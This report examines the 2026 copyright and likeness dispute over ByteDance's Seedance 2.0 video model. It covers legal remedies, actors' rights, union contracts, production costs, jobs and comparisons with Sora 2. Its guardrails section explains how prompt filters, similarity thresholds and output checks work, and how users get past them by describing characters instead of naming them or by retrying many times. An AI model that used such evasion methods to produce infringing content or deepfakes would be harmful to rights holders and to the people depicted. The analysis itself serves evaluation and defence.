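Governments can put pressure on ByteDance without waiting for a court, although several of the best-known moves could not force it to do anything. For example, in a letter sent on 17 March 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called on ByteDance to shut Seedance down and "excise unlicensed intellectual property from its data holdings", according to Senator Blackburn's office. Two senators cannot order a company to do either, but a congressional committee could demand documents from ByteDance's American companies, and Congress could pass a law.

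The senators also mentioned that China is on the US trade representative's Priority Watch List, an annual list of countries that the United States considers especially bad at protecting intellectual property. Being listed carries no automatic penalty, but it can lead to negotiations or a trade investigation, which can end in tariffs. The United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 after such an investigation into technology and intellectual property. However, tariffs on goods such as furniture would punish ByteDance only indirectly. The trade representative also keeps a list of "notorious markets" for piracy, which names individual services. The MPA regularly suggests candidates for that list, but inclusion mainly damages a company's reputation.

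The US International Trade Commission can block imports that infringe copyright. It could not easily use this power against Seedance, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the power covers physical goods and not files sent over the internet.

The strongest American enforcement tool is not a copyright law but the 2024 law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States. That law names ByteDance and covers other apps that it operates. App stores and hosting companies that keep such an app available can face fines of up to $5,000 per user. Read literally, the law could cover a Seedance app that ByteDance runs itself, outside the joint venture. Only the Justice Department can enforce these penalties, so a studio could ask it to act but could not force it to. The government repeatedly postponed enforcement against TikTok while it arranged the sale.

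Japan's government opened its own inquiry into Seedance because users had made clips of Japanese characters as well as American ones. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk mentions one of a fight between Luffy of *One Piece* and Goku of *Dragon Ball*. Japan's 2025 law on AI lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties. The government could therefore press ByteDance to block anime characters, but Japanese publishers would have to go to court to compel it. Japanese copyright law is also unusually permissive about AI training, generally allowing it unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

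China's own regulators have the most direct power over ByteDance. Under the 2023 rules, they can order a provider to correct violations and suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. They may be reluctant to suspend a leading Chinese AI product on behalf of Hollywood, but they do consider foreign relations. *The Evolving Relationship* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2026), written by a specialist on the court, suggests that the court may have timed its September guidance for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was under discussion.

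## What did actors and film workers stand to lose, and what protects them?

Actors stood to lose control of their faces and voices, and film workers feared losing jobs to a tool that could make a fight scene without a crew. Copyright does little for either group, because it doesn't protect a face and studios own the rights to most of the films their workers make. American actors rely on state laws and on a union contract that binds the studios but not ByteDance. A federal bill that would help them had not passed by late November 2026. Hollywood had lost much of its work before Seedance 2.0 appeared, but in China AI has already made short dramas far cheaper to produce.

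### Rights to a face in the United States

Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt had more reason than any studio to complain about the clip of them fighting. American actors in their position can use the *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law, and *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the result as a patchwork.

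California's statute bars anyone from knowingly using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in a product or an advertisement without consent. A person who sues successfully can recover their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. Judges there also recognise a broader right, under which Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford in 1988. Ford's advertising agency had hired a singer to imitate her in a car commercial after she turned it down.

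Cruise would have an easy case against an advertisement for Seedance that starred his double. He would have a harder case over Ruairi Robinson's post, because Robinson wasn't selling anything. Cruise might do better against ByteDance, which charges for videos and so arguably sells his likeness as part of a product.

Either defendant could argue free speech. California courts ask whether a work transforms the person's likeness or just reproduces it. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the makers of a video game that showed real college footballers playing football, which is what they were known for. A realistic video of Tom Cruise in an action scene raises much the same problem. But courts give wide protection to films about real people, and Robinson could call the dialogue about Jeffrey Epstein satire.

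The developer Aron Peterson suspected that the clip copied footage of two stuntmen. If it did, the stuntmen have the weakest claim of anyone involved, because viewers can't recognise them under the actors' faces and whoever filmed them probably owns the footage.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also covers companies that supply the technology, but only if their tool's main purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without permission. Seedance makes all kinds of video, so ByteDance could probably avoid liability under this law. For the same reason, the studios would struggle to show that ByteDance had tailored the model to copyright infringement.

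Actors can also have trouble getting a clip removed from social media. A 1996 federal law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applies the exception only to federal rights, so an actor there generally can't use state publicity law against the website. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in 2021 and let a television presenter sue Facebook over advertisements that used her photograph.

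### The NO FAKES bill

The main federal law on deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, the Act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires social media companies to have a process for removing them. It does not cover non-sexual deepfakes, such as a video of a fist fight between two film stars.

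The NO FAKES bill would go much further by giving everyone, famous or not, a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Donaldson explains that people and companies could be liable for making or distributing an unauthorised replica, as could a platform that hosted one knowing it was unauthorised. The person depicted could also send the platform a notice to have the clip removed. If the poster objected, the platform would restore the clip unless the person depicted sued within 14 days. Because the right would be federal intellectual property, actors in California should be able to use it against websites too.

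The bill wouldn't settle whether ByteDance or the user makes a Seedance video. If a user types Cruise's name and the model generates his face, ByteDance could still argue that the user produced the replica.

Members of Congress introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the fourth in roughly three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). By 16 June, an open letter supporting the bill from members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had drawn 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June.

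The NO FAKES Act then stalled in the full Senate. On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn, who in March had urged ByteDance to shut down Seedance, tried to pass it through a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for it in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he was worried about satire, including articles in *The Onion* and the AI images that President Trump posts. On 21 November, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still asking Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

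The bill exempts parody, news reporting and criticism, which answers part of Cruz's objection. The takedown process is harder to defend. A platform that receives a notice has to guess whether a clip counts as parody, and deleting the clip carries less legal risk than leaving it up. A joke about the news can also lose its relevance within two weeks. In *Tell Congress* (2026), Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship." Her group would prefer a law aimed at the privacy harms of AI replicas.

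### Portrait and voice rights in China

China's national law on likeness is clearer than America's. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, bars anyone from making, using or publishing a person's portrait without consent, and it specifically mentions forgery using information technology. A portrait is any image by which others can recognise the person, and the code extends similar protection to voices. Unlike older Chinese law, it doesn't require the person to show that anyone made money. The code allows exceptions for uses such as news reporting and private study.

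Courts have already applied these rules to AI. A company that owned a voice actor's audiobook recordings passed them to a software firm, which built a product that could read any text aloud in her voice. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that owning the recordings didn't give the company the right to license an AI copy of her voice, and awarded her RMB 250,000 (about $35,000).

That ruling would help someone like Pan Tianhong, the Chinese blogger who recognised his own voice in a Seedance clip. Cruise's case would be more complicated, because when someone's portrait rights are infringed online, Chinese courts apply the law of the place where the victim usually lives. A Beijing court might therefore have to interpret an American state's publicity law.

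Since January 2023, Chinese regulations have also required services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. ByteDance later went further and restricted the use of real faces.

### What the actors' union said, and what it won

SAG-AFTRA represents around 160,000 people, including actors, stunt performers and puppeteers, according to the camera website Newsshooter. On Friday 13 February, the day after Seedance's launch, it said that it "stands with the studios" in condemning the model. It also complained about the use of its members' voices and likenesses, which it said "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood", according to *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026). SAG-AFTRA set no deadline in the statement and asked for no particular safeguard.

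In a statement the same day, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of arts unions and trade groups, called the launch an attack on creators everywhere and wanted the authorities to use every legal means to stop it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall told Information Age that she understood the possible commercial harm to Disney, but was more concerned about the "personal, moral, emotional harms" to people whom the videos imitate. Besides actors, those harms can affect people who have no films to sell and no union to represent them.

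In the same month that SAG-AFTRA stood with the studios against ByteDance, it was negotiating with them over their own use of AI. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Members later ratified it with over 91% approval (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030.

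The contract separates two kinds of AI performer. A *digital replica* copies a real performer, as the Cruise and Pitt clip did. A *synthetic* looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as any particular person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that caused an outcry in Hollywood in 2025.

The union had expected to propose a "Tilly Tax" on synthetic performers, which would require producers to pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected this because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. Instead, they agreed not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human performer and a digital replica of one. A producer who wants to use a synthetic must notify the union and bargain with it. If the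 two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the human's lost pay.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, especially since a dispute could take about a month to resolve. That seems plausible for a film with a fixed shooting schedule. The uncertainty will deter producers less if arbitrators start to accept lower costs as "value".

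The terms on digital replicas are more precise. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes:

- Replicas made from ordinary film footage now get the same protection as those made by scanning the actor.
- Producers may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.
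- For films and series that start shooting from July 2027, producers need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- An actor who supplies a ready-made replica must receive at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them.

The contract doesn't bind ByteDance, which didn't sign it. Many crew members belong to a different union, IATSE. According to Duke University, IATSE published principles in 2023 in which it accepted AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it.

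### "Likely over for us"

Screenwriter Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the *Deadpool* films, replied to Robinson's clip on X: "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." He expected that one person at a computer would soon be able to make a film that looked as good as a Hollywood release, though he thought it would be bad unless that person had talent. His forecast therefore mainly concerned the hundreds of other people who work on a film.

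Robinson himself seemed less sure. In the post Reese answered, he wrote that if the people declaring Hollywood "cooked" were right, they might be "cooked too". He may have meant that making such clips is no longer much of a business if anyone can do it.

Peterson challenged the clip as evidence. If two stuntmen performed the fight and a camera crew filmed it, the clip shows that AI can replace faces convincingly, which threatens actors' control of their likenesses but still leaves work for stunt performers. But his objection applies only to this clip. A model that can't choreograph a good fight from text in 2026 may be able to a year or two later.

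### What nine cents buys

One claim was that Seedance had copied an expensive film shot for nine cents. One outside company charges $0.30 per second, so even the shortest clip, at 4 seconds, costs $1.20 there. Prices in China may be lower. TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, an opinion column from November 2026, puts the entry-level price of AI video at tenths of a yuan per second. A 4-second clip would cost about nine cents at 0.16 yuan per second, so the figure is possible for a single attempt at the bottom of that range.

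Failed attempts add little to the cost of a shot. In ByteDance's own tests, only about one text-to-video clip in ten got full marks for motion. A director who insisted on that standard might need ten attempts at a 4-second shot, which would cost $12 in total at the outside company's price.

The nine cents also leave out a larger expense, which is people's work. The same column puts the cost of a finished AI drama with realistic actors at 800 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $110 to $140) per minute. Generating one minute of video once, at $0.30 per second, costs $18. Most of the rest presumably pays for writing, planning the shots, preparing reference images, editing and further attempts. The nine cents don't cover the cost of inventing the shot either. The original film-makers had to decide what it should look like and find out whether it would work, whereas the person copying it already knew both.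 The price also excludes a licence from the studio or the actors.

Even with those costs added, using AI saves money. The column puts the cost of a live-action *micro-drama*, a series of very short episodes for phones, at 500,000 to 1 million yuan in 2023. At current AI prices, 80 episodes of 90 seconds each would cost 96,000 to 120,000 yuan, between about a tenth and a quarter as much. The gap with prestige television is larger, though viewers would easily tell the two products apart. *Ruyi's Royal Love in the Palace*, a Chinese costume drama that began filming in 2016, employed a crew of 600 and cost 300 million yuan, or roughly 77,000 yuan per minute over 87 episodes of about 45 minutes.

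### What has happened to jobs

The change is clearest in China's micro-drama business. The TMTPost column cites figures from the broadcasting regulator showing that companies and individuals released nearly 550,000 micro-dramas in the first ten months of 2026, over 94 per cent of which were AI-made. It also describes teams of four or five people producing 80 episodes in five days. These figures measure output and cost, not employment. Many of the AI series might never have been made at live-action prices, so not all of them replaced work for actors and crew.

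Production of longer Chinese dramas has fallen too. The four biggest streaming services started shooting 28 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 53 in the same quarter of 2024. Seedance 2.0 can't have caused much of the drop, because it came out halfway through the quarter and producers plan such series long in advance. Free micro-dramas had been drawing viewers away for years, many of them to Hongguo, an app that ByteDance also owns. Feng Ji, founder of the games company Game Science, predicts that ordinary video will eventually cost little more than the computing power used to make it.

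Hollywood's lost work is easier to measure but harder to attribute to AI. In Los Angeles, film crews worked 36,792 shoot days in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025, a fall of 46 per cent. The county's film and sound jobs fell from about 142,000 in 2022 to about 100,000 by late 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of the decline came before OpenAI publicly released its first Sora video generator in December 2024, and all of it came before Seedance 2.0.

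Masunaga, in the *Los Angeles Times*, attributes the fall in filming to cheaper locations elsewhere, the pandemic, the 2023 strikes and cuts in studio spending. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) similarly concludes that California's creative economy is shrinking "But Not Because of AI". Film, television and sound employment in the state has fallen by 29.6 per cent since late 2022. The study covers 2022 to 2025, so it can't show what effect newer models will have.

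The first figures from 2026 are mixed. Los Angeles County lost another 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May, according to the trade website People Matters. But filming there had begun to recover as California expanded its tax credits. Luminate (2026) cites a report that shoot days rose by nearly 11 per cent. If shoot days keep rising while employment keeps falling, AI will become a more convincing explanation for the job losses than it was in 2025.

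Animation may show the effect first because it needs no sets or locations. In People Matters, professionals say AI is replacing whole stages of the work, such as storyboarding and clean-up, and some creators report savings of up to 90 per cent. These are individual reports, probably from the projects where AI worked best, and nobody can calculate job losses from them.

### Where the studios and the workers part ways

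In its February statement, the Motion Picture Association argued that copyright "underpins millions of American jobs". Workers benefit when people pay for films. But the studios owned their copyrights throughout the recent losses, and copyright law doesn't require them to film in Los Angeles or to hire people instead of using AI.

A licence could satisfy a studio without helping the people who made its films. Disney's deal with OpenAI, for example, covered more than 200 characters. The artists who designed such characters usually have no say in licensing them, because the studio owns what its employees create. Actors have more protection when a character has their face. In the 1990s, Paramount licensed *Cheers* to a company that put robots resembling two of the show's regulars in airport bars. The actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued, and in 1997 the Ninth Circuit let their case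 go ahead even though Paramount owned the characters. By the same reasoning, owning Walter White wouldn't by itself allow Sony to license Bryan Cranston's face.

Actors have weaker protection when their performances are used to train AI. Under the new SAG-AFTRA contract, a studio must notify the union if it sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial AI model on union members' performances. If the union asks, the studio must also discuss the deal, including payment "if any". The union can't veto the deal, and the contract doesn't guarantee actors a share of the money. These duties also appear not to cover a model that a studio builds for itself or commissions for its own use, as Lionsgate did with Runway.

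## What did ByteDance change after the complaints, and did it work?

ByteDance restricted the use of real faces, added filters for protected characters and labelled Seedance's videos as AI-made. In March 2026 it also briefly delayed the model's launch outside China, but the model was on sale abroad by 25 March and reached the United States on 7 April. The filters evidently stop some requests, including harmless ones. But nobody appears to have published a test of the same prompts before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much harder it became to make a video of Spider-Man.

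### The first limits, in February

ByteDance made its first changes before the MPA complained. It suspended the feature that had imitated the blogger Pan Tianhong's voice from a photograph, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). On 9 February, Jimeng's operators announced that users could no longer upload realistic pictures or videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao also added a live check that required users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar.

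The ban applied only to what users uploaded, which may be why it didn't prevent the clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt that Ruairi Robinson posted two days later. The model may have generated the actors' faces from their names, in which case checking uploads would have made no difference. Aron Peterson suspected that someone had uploaded pictures of the actors. If so, either they did it before the ban or the check failed to detect two very famous actors.

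ByteDance's statement of 15 February promised stronger safeguards without describing them. The company may have been more specific in China. According to an AI-generated timeline accompanying Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026), Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, announced on the social network Weibo the same day that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. If the timeline is right, ByteDance had already promised to stop what the studios were complaining about when Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony wrote to it.

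The studios weren't reassured. Five days after ByteDance's promise, the MPA sent a letter describing social media as "replete with" videos containing its members' characters, Axios reported. This is limited evidence of whether ByteDance's changes worked, because clips made before 15 February were still circulating. On 24 February, the journalist Charles Pulliam-Moore wrote in *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope* (2026) that ByteDance had yet to release a version that kept users from making footage the company had no right to create.

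### The postponed launch

On 14 March, The Information reported that ByteDance had put the global launch on hold because of the copyright disputes, citing two people with direct knowledge. Caixin confirmed the decision two days later with sources close to the company.

The Decoder reports that ByteDance had planned to launch in mid-March, with a separate app for consumers outside China and access through BytePlus for businesses. Its lawyers were now working through the disputes while its engineers, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026), were adding safeguards against further violations.

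People in China could still use the model during the pause, though under tighter rules. Paying users there complained that the filters now rejected harmless prompts much more often. Business customers reportedly had to commit at least 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million) before ByteDance would negotiate, and they could distribute their videos only within China. The distribution limit made legal sense, since US copyright law doesn't apply to a clip that a company makes and shows entirely in China, but it would have been hard to enforce once a customer had the file.

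### Back on sale, region by region

Consumers abroad got the model inside CapCut. Paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico got it first, according to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). On 25 March, CapCut added other markets in Africa, South America and the Middle East. It extended the release to parts of Europe on 28 March, to Japan on 31 March and to the United States on 7 April.

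The first foreign release therefore came no more than eleven days after the news of the pause. Even American users waited only about three weeks past the original mid-March date. Some may have waited longer, since CapCut warned that the model "might take some time" to reach everyone, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*. CapCut also planned to add the model to Dreamina and Pippit, its marketing tool.

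ByteDance was more cautious with American businesses. BytePlus offered the model to business customers in more than 100 countries, but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. Outside companies such as Higgsfield also sold access.

CapCut's American launch also made it easier to sue ByteDance over Seedance in the United States, because the company now had paying customers there. When CapCut announced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, it left the United States off the list of launch regions, although it offered the new Seedream image model there. The legal risk may be the reason, but CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) doesn't give one.

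### Which guardrails ByteDance has confirmed

CapCut tested Seedance 2.0 before its release with an outside *red-teaming* partner, a group that tries to make a system misbehave so its developers can fix the weaknesses. CapCut didn't name the partner or publish the results. It did confirm several kinds of guardrail in its spring and July announcements, mostly in general terms.

| Guardrail | What ByteDance had confirmed by the end of July 2026 |
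|---|---|
| Prompt filters | CapCut blocks prompts that break its rules |
| Checks on uploads | CapCut blocks source material that breaks its rules |
| Limits on real faces | CapCut and BytePlus restrict videos made from pictures of real people |
| Checks on finished videos | CapCut reviews videos before users see them, but has not said whether it compares them with known characters |
| Visible and invisible watermarks | CapCut uses both |
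| Provenance labels | CapCut and BytePlus both attach them |
| Takedown channels | CapCut accepts reports in the app and works with copyright owners |
| Removing works from training | Not confirmed |

### Filtering what goes in

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden names. It costs little and blocks the most obvious requests before the company uses any computing power on them. But it misses characters who are described rather than named, and a list in English and Chinese may miss a name in Portuguese. It can also block innocent requests, since Thor is a Norse god and Batman is a city in Turkey. A language model can judge the whole prompt instead, which should help it recognise described characters and allow requests about the city, though it will also make mistakes.

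If Seedance 2.0 expands users' prompts as version 1.0 did, ByteDance would need to filter the expanded prompt as well as the original. Otherwise, a request for a video-game plumber could pass the filter and then be expanded into a description of Mario.

Developers can also use prompt rewriting as a guardrail, replacing a character's name with a generic description. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach and found that it wasn't enough without other methods, such as *negative prompts*, which tell the model what to leave out. A prompt for "a superhero who climbs walls" may still produce Spider-Man, because few other superheroes in the model's training data do that.

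Checking an uploaded picture requires a different technique. Software typically turns the picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, designed so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then compares the list with stored ones for known characters. A common measure is cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists. An *s* near 1 means a close match, and an *s* near 0 means the pictures have little in common. The company chooses a threshold and blocks anything above it. A low threshold catches a child's drawing of Darth Vader but may also block an original robot in black armour. A higher threshold lets the robot through, but probably the drawing too.

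A better measure of similarity wouldn't solve the legal problem. The filter can't determine from a picture of Grogu whether the uploader works for Disney, and it can't easily distinguish a parody that qualifies as fair use from an ordinary copy. It may also need to treat versions of the same character differently, because the Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) is out of copyright in the United States but some later versions are not.

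Limits on faces are simpler because the software only has to detect a realistic face, not identify whose it is. They protect unknown people as well as film stars, but they also prevent a director from uploading pictures of actors who have agreed to take part. Approved BytePlus customers can get round this by choosing from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or by getting explicit permission from a real person.

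The software can still mistake an invented face for a real one. In its developer instructions for Seedance 2.5, Cloudflare describes an option that sends pictures of AI-made characters through ByteDance's library of virtual avatars, because face or deepfake checks might otherwise block them. A limit on uploaded faces also doesn't stop a user from typing "Tom Cruise", which CapCut has to catch with its prompt filter or its review of the finished video.

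### Checking what comes out

Checking the finished video is potentially the most useful check, because it can catch Darth Vader whether the user named him, described him or uploaded his picture. The company can use the same kind of comparison as for uploads, but a 15-second clip at 24 frames per second has 360 frames to compare. Checking one frame per second would take much less computation, but could miss a character who appears for half a second.

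The check can also find only characters in the company's reference collection. Studios can supply pictures of Superman from every angle, but an independent animator whose character is popular in one country may not know that the collection exists. Such filters therefore tend to protect the owners who complain most effectively, who in this dispute were Hollywood studios.

By the time the service blocks a video at this stage, the company has already paid to generate it and the customer has waited for it. If the service still charges for the video, a customer whose video was wrongly blocked loses money.

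### Labels, watermarks and takedowns

The remaining guardrails apply after someone has made a video. A visible watermark labels a clip as AI-made, but anyone can crop it out or cover it. An *invisible watermark* is a set of tiny changes to the picture or sound that software can detect but people don't notice. A good one survives compression and light editing, though heavy editing can damage it. CapCut claims that its invisible watermark works even on clips altered or shared elsewhere, but it hasn't published an error rate.

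A reliable invisible watermark would let ByteDance check whether Seedance made a clip that a studio complained about. But CapCut presented the watermark as a way for the company to identify clips, and didn't offer studios the detector.

*C2PA Content Credentials*, a different kind of label, use an industry standard to attach a digitally signed record to a file, stating which tool made or edited it. The signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. But many ways of copying a video, such as recording the screen, don't preserve the record, so a file without one could still come from Seedance.

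Whether a video has a visible watermark may depend on where the customer bought access. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that all videos from the CapCut release would carry visible watermarks. Developers who use Seedance 2.5 through Cloudflare can choose to add a watermark, but the setting is off by default. ByteDance may still put an invisible watermark in those videos, but a viewer wouldn't know it was there.

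These labels don't make an infringing clip lawful. A video of Elsa with "AI-generated" in the corner still copies Disney's character. Labels are more useful against deception, such as a fake confession by a politician, and for tracing clips that someone wants removed.

Users and copyright owners can report clips that the filters miss. CapCut can then delete a clip from its own service, suspend the account and add the character to its filters, but it can't delete a copy on X. Clips also spread faster than takedowns can remove them. The Cruise and Pitt video, for example, drew most of its attention within days.

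### Taking works out of the training data

Several studios had also wanted their works removed from the training data, but ByteDance has not announced that it removed any. Retraining Seedance without those works would be very expensive.

A cheaper method is *machine unlearning*, which adjusts an existing model so that it no longer produces certain things. Unlearning can weaken the link between the name "Spider-Man" and his costume, but the model may still draw the costume if a prompt describes it. Unlearning can also make the model worse at drawing similar things, such as other people in tight red suits.

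Even if Seedance weren't trained on the studios' films, it could learn their characters from other material, as the image model CommonCanvas did, and users could still upload pictures of them. Studios that want payment for the use of their films have good reason to demand deletion, but a studio that mainly wants to stop Spider-Man clips would probably benefit more from a good check on finished videos.

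### What the tests show

There is little public evidence of how well the filters work. On 31 March, The Next Web cited tests by unnamed industry observers in which creative prompts still got past the filters. The results were "likeness-adjacent", meaning they evoked a real person or a protected character without quite reproducing one. Some may have been lawful, since copyright doesn't protect a general resemblance to a type of hero. The Next Web didn't report how many prompts the observers tried or how many the filters blocked.

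Atlas Cloud's *Is Hollywood trying to shut down Seedance 2.0* describes another test, which an outside publication ran in mid-April. Atlas Cloud sells access to Seedance, but it calls the test a snapshot by one outlet, not a systematic audit. Results were better for the studios by August, when Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* reported research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's characters. Because that research concerns a newer model, it can't show how well the spring filters worked on Seedance 2.0.

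A proper test would use a fixed list of characters, with a name, description and picture for each, and a set of lawful requests to measure false alarms. The image benchmark with 201 protected entities shows that researchers can do this on a reasonable scale. The number of prompts affects how precise the result is. If a filter blocked 90 of 100 prompts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent. Outsiders can no longer run the February service, so only ByteDance could easily produce a figure for the period before the changes.

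A filter that is usually right can still leave both studios and customers unhappy. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 prompts ask for a protected character, and that the filter blocks 90 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest. It would block 180 unlawful requests and 294 lawful ones, so about 62 per cent of the requests it refused would be lawful. These numbers are invented, but they show how the Chinese users' complaints could be justified even if the filter rarely made mistakes. ByteDance could loosen the filter to block fewer lawful requests, but it would then let through more Spider-Man clips.

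Users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one clip. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, and a service can suspend an account after repeated refusals. But a single clip can go viral, so the share of prompts blocked is a poor guide to how many famous characters will appear on social media.

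### Was ByteDance stalling?

The two US senators who wrote to ByteDance in March called its promise of better safeguards a delay tactic. Events in early February partly support them. When a Chinese blogger complained about his voice, ByteDance suspended the feature and banned realistic uploads within days of opening the test, so it could apparently act fast when it wanted to. Yet it launched the model on 12 February with weak protection for famous characters, and 38 days passed between its promise and the 25 March release, when it finally gave the public some detail about its new safeguards.

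The comparison is a little unfair, because switching off a feature is much easier than building a filter that recognises thousands of characters. But ByteDance could easily have added a list of the best-known names before the launch. It could also have closed the Chinese service while its engineers worked. Instead, it paused only the foreign launch, which avoided new legal risks abroad while its existing customers kept making videos.

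The charge of stalling is less convincing from March onward. Complaints from paying users suggest that ByteDance had tightened its filters enough to annoy them, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only pretending to act. It also gave up its planned launch date while competing with Kling and Veo. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports further safeguards after the August agreement, so the spring filters evidently could still be improved.

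ByteDance still decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It brought Seedance to American customers three weeks after the senators asked it to shut the model down and more than four months before it reached an agreement with the MPA.

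## How did Hollywood's reaction differ from its reaction to OpenAI's Sora 2?

Hollywood objected to both models, but it reacted to Seedance 2.0 faster and more formally. After OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, the MPA took six days to comment publicly and sent no cease-and-desist letter. Disney is the only studio known to have written to OpenAI in the first week. In December it agreed to license its characters to OpenAI, but the licence never took effect because OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora. The most likely reasons for the different reactions are that OpenAI quickly offered copyright owners something specific, and that the studios had already been through one such launch when Seedance appeared.

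### Opposite rules for characters and faces

Sora 2 makes short clips with dialogue and sound effects. Reuters' *OpenAI launches new AI video app spun from copyrighted content* (2025) gives their maximum length at launch as 10 seconds. OpenAI released Sora 2 with an app, also called Sora, where people could share their videos in a feed much like TikTok's. The app was invitation-only at first, but it soon reached a million downloads, according to CNBC's *Top Hollywood agencies slam OpenAI’s Sora as ‘exploitation’* (2025).

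OpenAI let Sora use characters until their owners objected (*opt-out*), but nobody was supposed to use the face or voice of a real person, such as an actor, until that person had agreed (*opt-in*). To agree, people recorded themselves in the app while moving their heads and reading random numbers aloud, which made it hard to sign up a celebrity using an old interview. They could then see drafts of any video that included them.

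Studios had little time to object to the opt-out policy. OpenAI began telling them about it roughly a week before the launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, reports that OpenAI would not accept a single request covering a studio's whole catalogue. Warner Bros. would therefore have had to list Batman, the Joker and Bugs Bunny separately, and add more characters as it released new films.

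Opting out of Sora 2 may have been difficult. The A.V. Club's *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them* summarises an investigation by *The Hollywood Reporter*, whose sources complained that OpenAI had no formal opt-out process, only a link for reporting violations one property at a time. An agency executive also claimed that OpenAI had no staff dedicated to copyright guardrails when it launched the app.

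Disney had opted out before Sora 2 launched, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Yet Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* describes Peter Griffin of *Family Guy*, a Disney character, as one of the characters that filled social media in the first days. Either Disney's request hadn't covered him or OpenAI's filter didn't catch him. Four months later, Disney complained about the same character in its letter to ByteDance.

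OpenAI's head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, defended the policy to Newcomer, saying that it gave users creative freedom and that everyone else was doing the same, so OpenAI had to keep up. OpenAI also said the policy continued the one it already had for still images, so it had evidently considered characters before the launch and decided to allow them.

### What Hollywood objected to

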